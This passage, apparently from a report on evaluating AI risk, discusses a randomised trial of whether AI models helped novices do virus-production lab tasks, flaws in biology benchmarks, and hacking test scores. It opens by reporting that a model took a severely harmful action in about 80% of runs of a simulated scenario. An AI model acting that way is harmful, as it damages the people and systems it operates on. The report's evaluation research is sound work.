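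Changing the models themselves has been slower. In a simulated repeat of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic credits changes in training for at least part of the improvement but could not find a single root cause. The harmful action is still common enough to be a strong reason to fix the network first.

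### From test scores to harm

A high score on a dangerous task does not show how much harm a model would cause. By mid-2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised trial to test whether they could also help beginners carry out the work in a real laboratory.

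The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers mainly measured the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

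| Core tasks completed | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by outside forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The observed difference could easily have been due to chance. Participants with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of those without it, but this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

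The models may still have helped beginners, because too few people finished in either group for the trial to detect an effect reliably. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only about 36% of the time. The participants were also novices at using AI for laboratory work, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

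The models in the trial are also old now. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do. A developer would be wrong to cite the trial in December 2026 as proof that its new model was safe, as would a plaintiff who treated a model's high mark on a biology exam as proof that it had enabled an attack.

Written tests can be inaccurate even as measures of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of four answers on a standard set of biology questions scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that a model could answer without reading them. A regulator that set a threshold on the original test might have restricted a model that scored well by picking long answers rather than by knowing biology.

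The choice of measure also matters in a real laboratory. This trial would have shown no benefit from AI under a rule that counted finished viruses, but a modest one under a rule that counted completed steps. Counting steps is more cautious, because a person who gets further this month may finish next year using a better model. It also yields more information from the same number of participants.

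A regulator could require a trial like this before a developer relied on the claim that its model would not help a novice. Such a trial would be expensive. Participants in this one attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, or about 22,600 hours of paid time in total. Eight weeks of work would also have taken up most of the period between Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and its public release of Fable. A large developer could afford this for an occasional major model, but could hardly do it for every update.

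Test scores are a better guide to harm in hacking than in biology, because a model can do the whole job of hacking itself. A beginner with excellent lab instructions may still contaminate his cells, but a model that exploits a flaw in a test has already done what would damage a real system. Moonshot's 81% is therefore stronger evidence that its model is dangerous than a similar score on a biology exam would be. The score doesn't measure how well real targets defend themselves, and Moonshot's test supplied the source code and a hint that a real attacker might lack.
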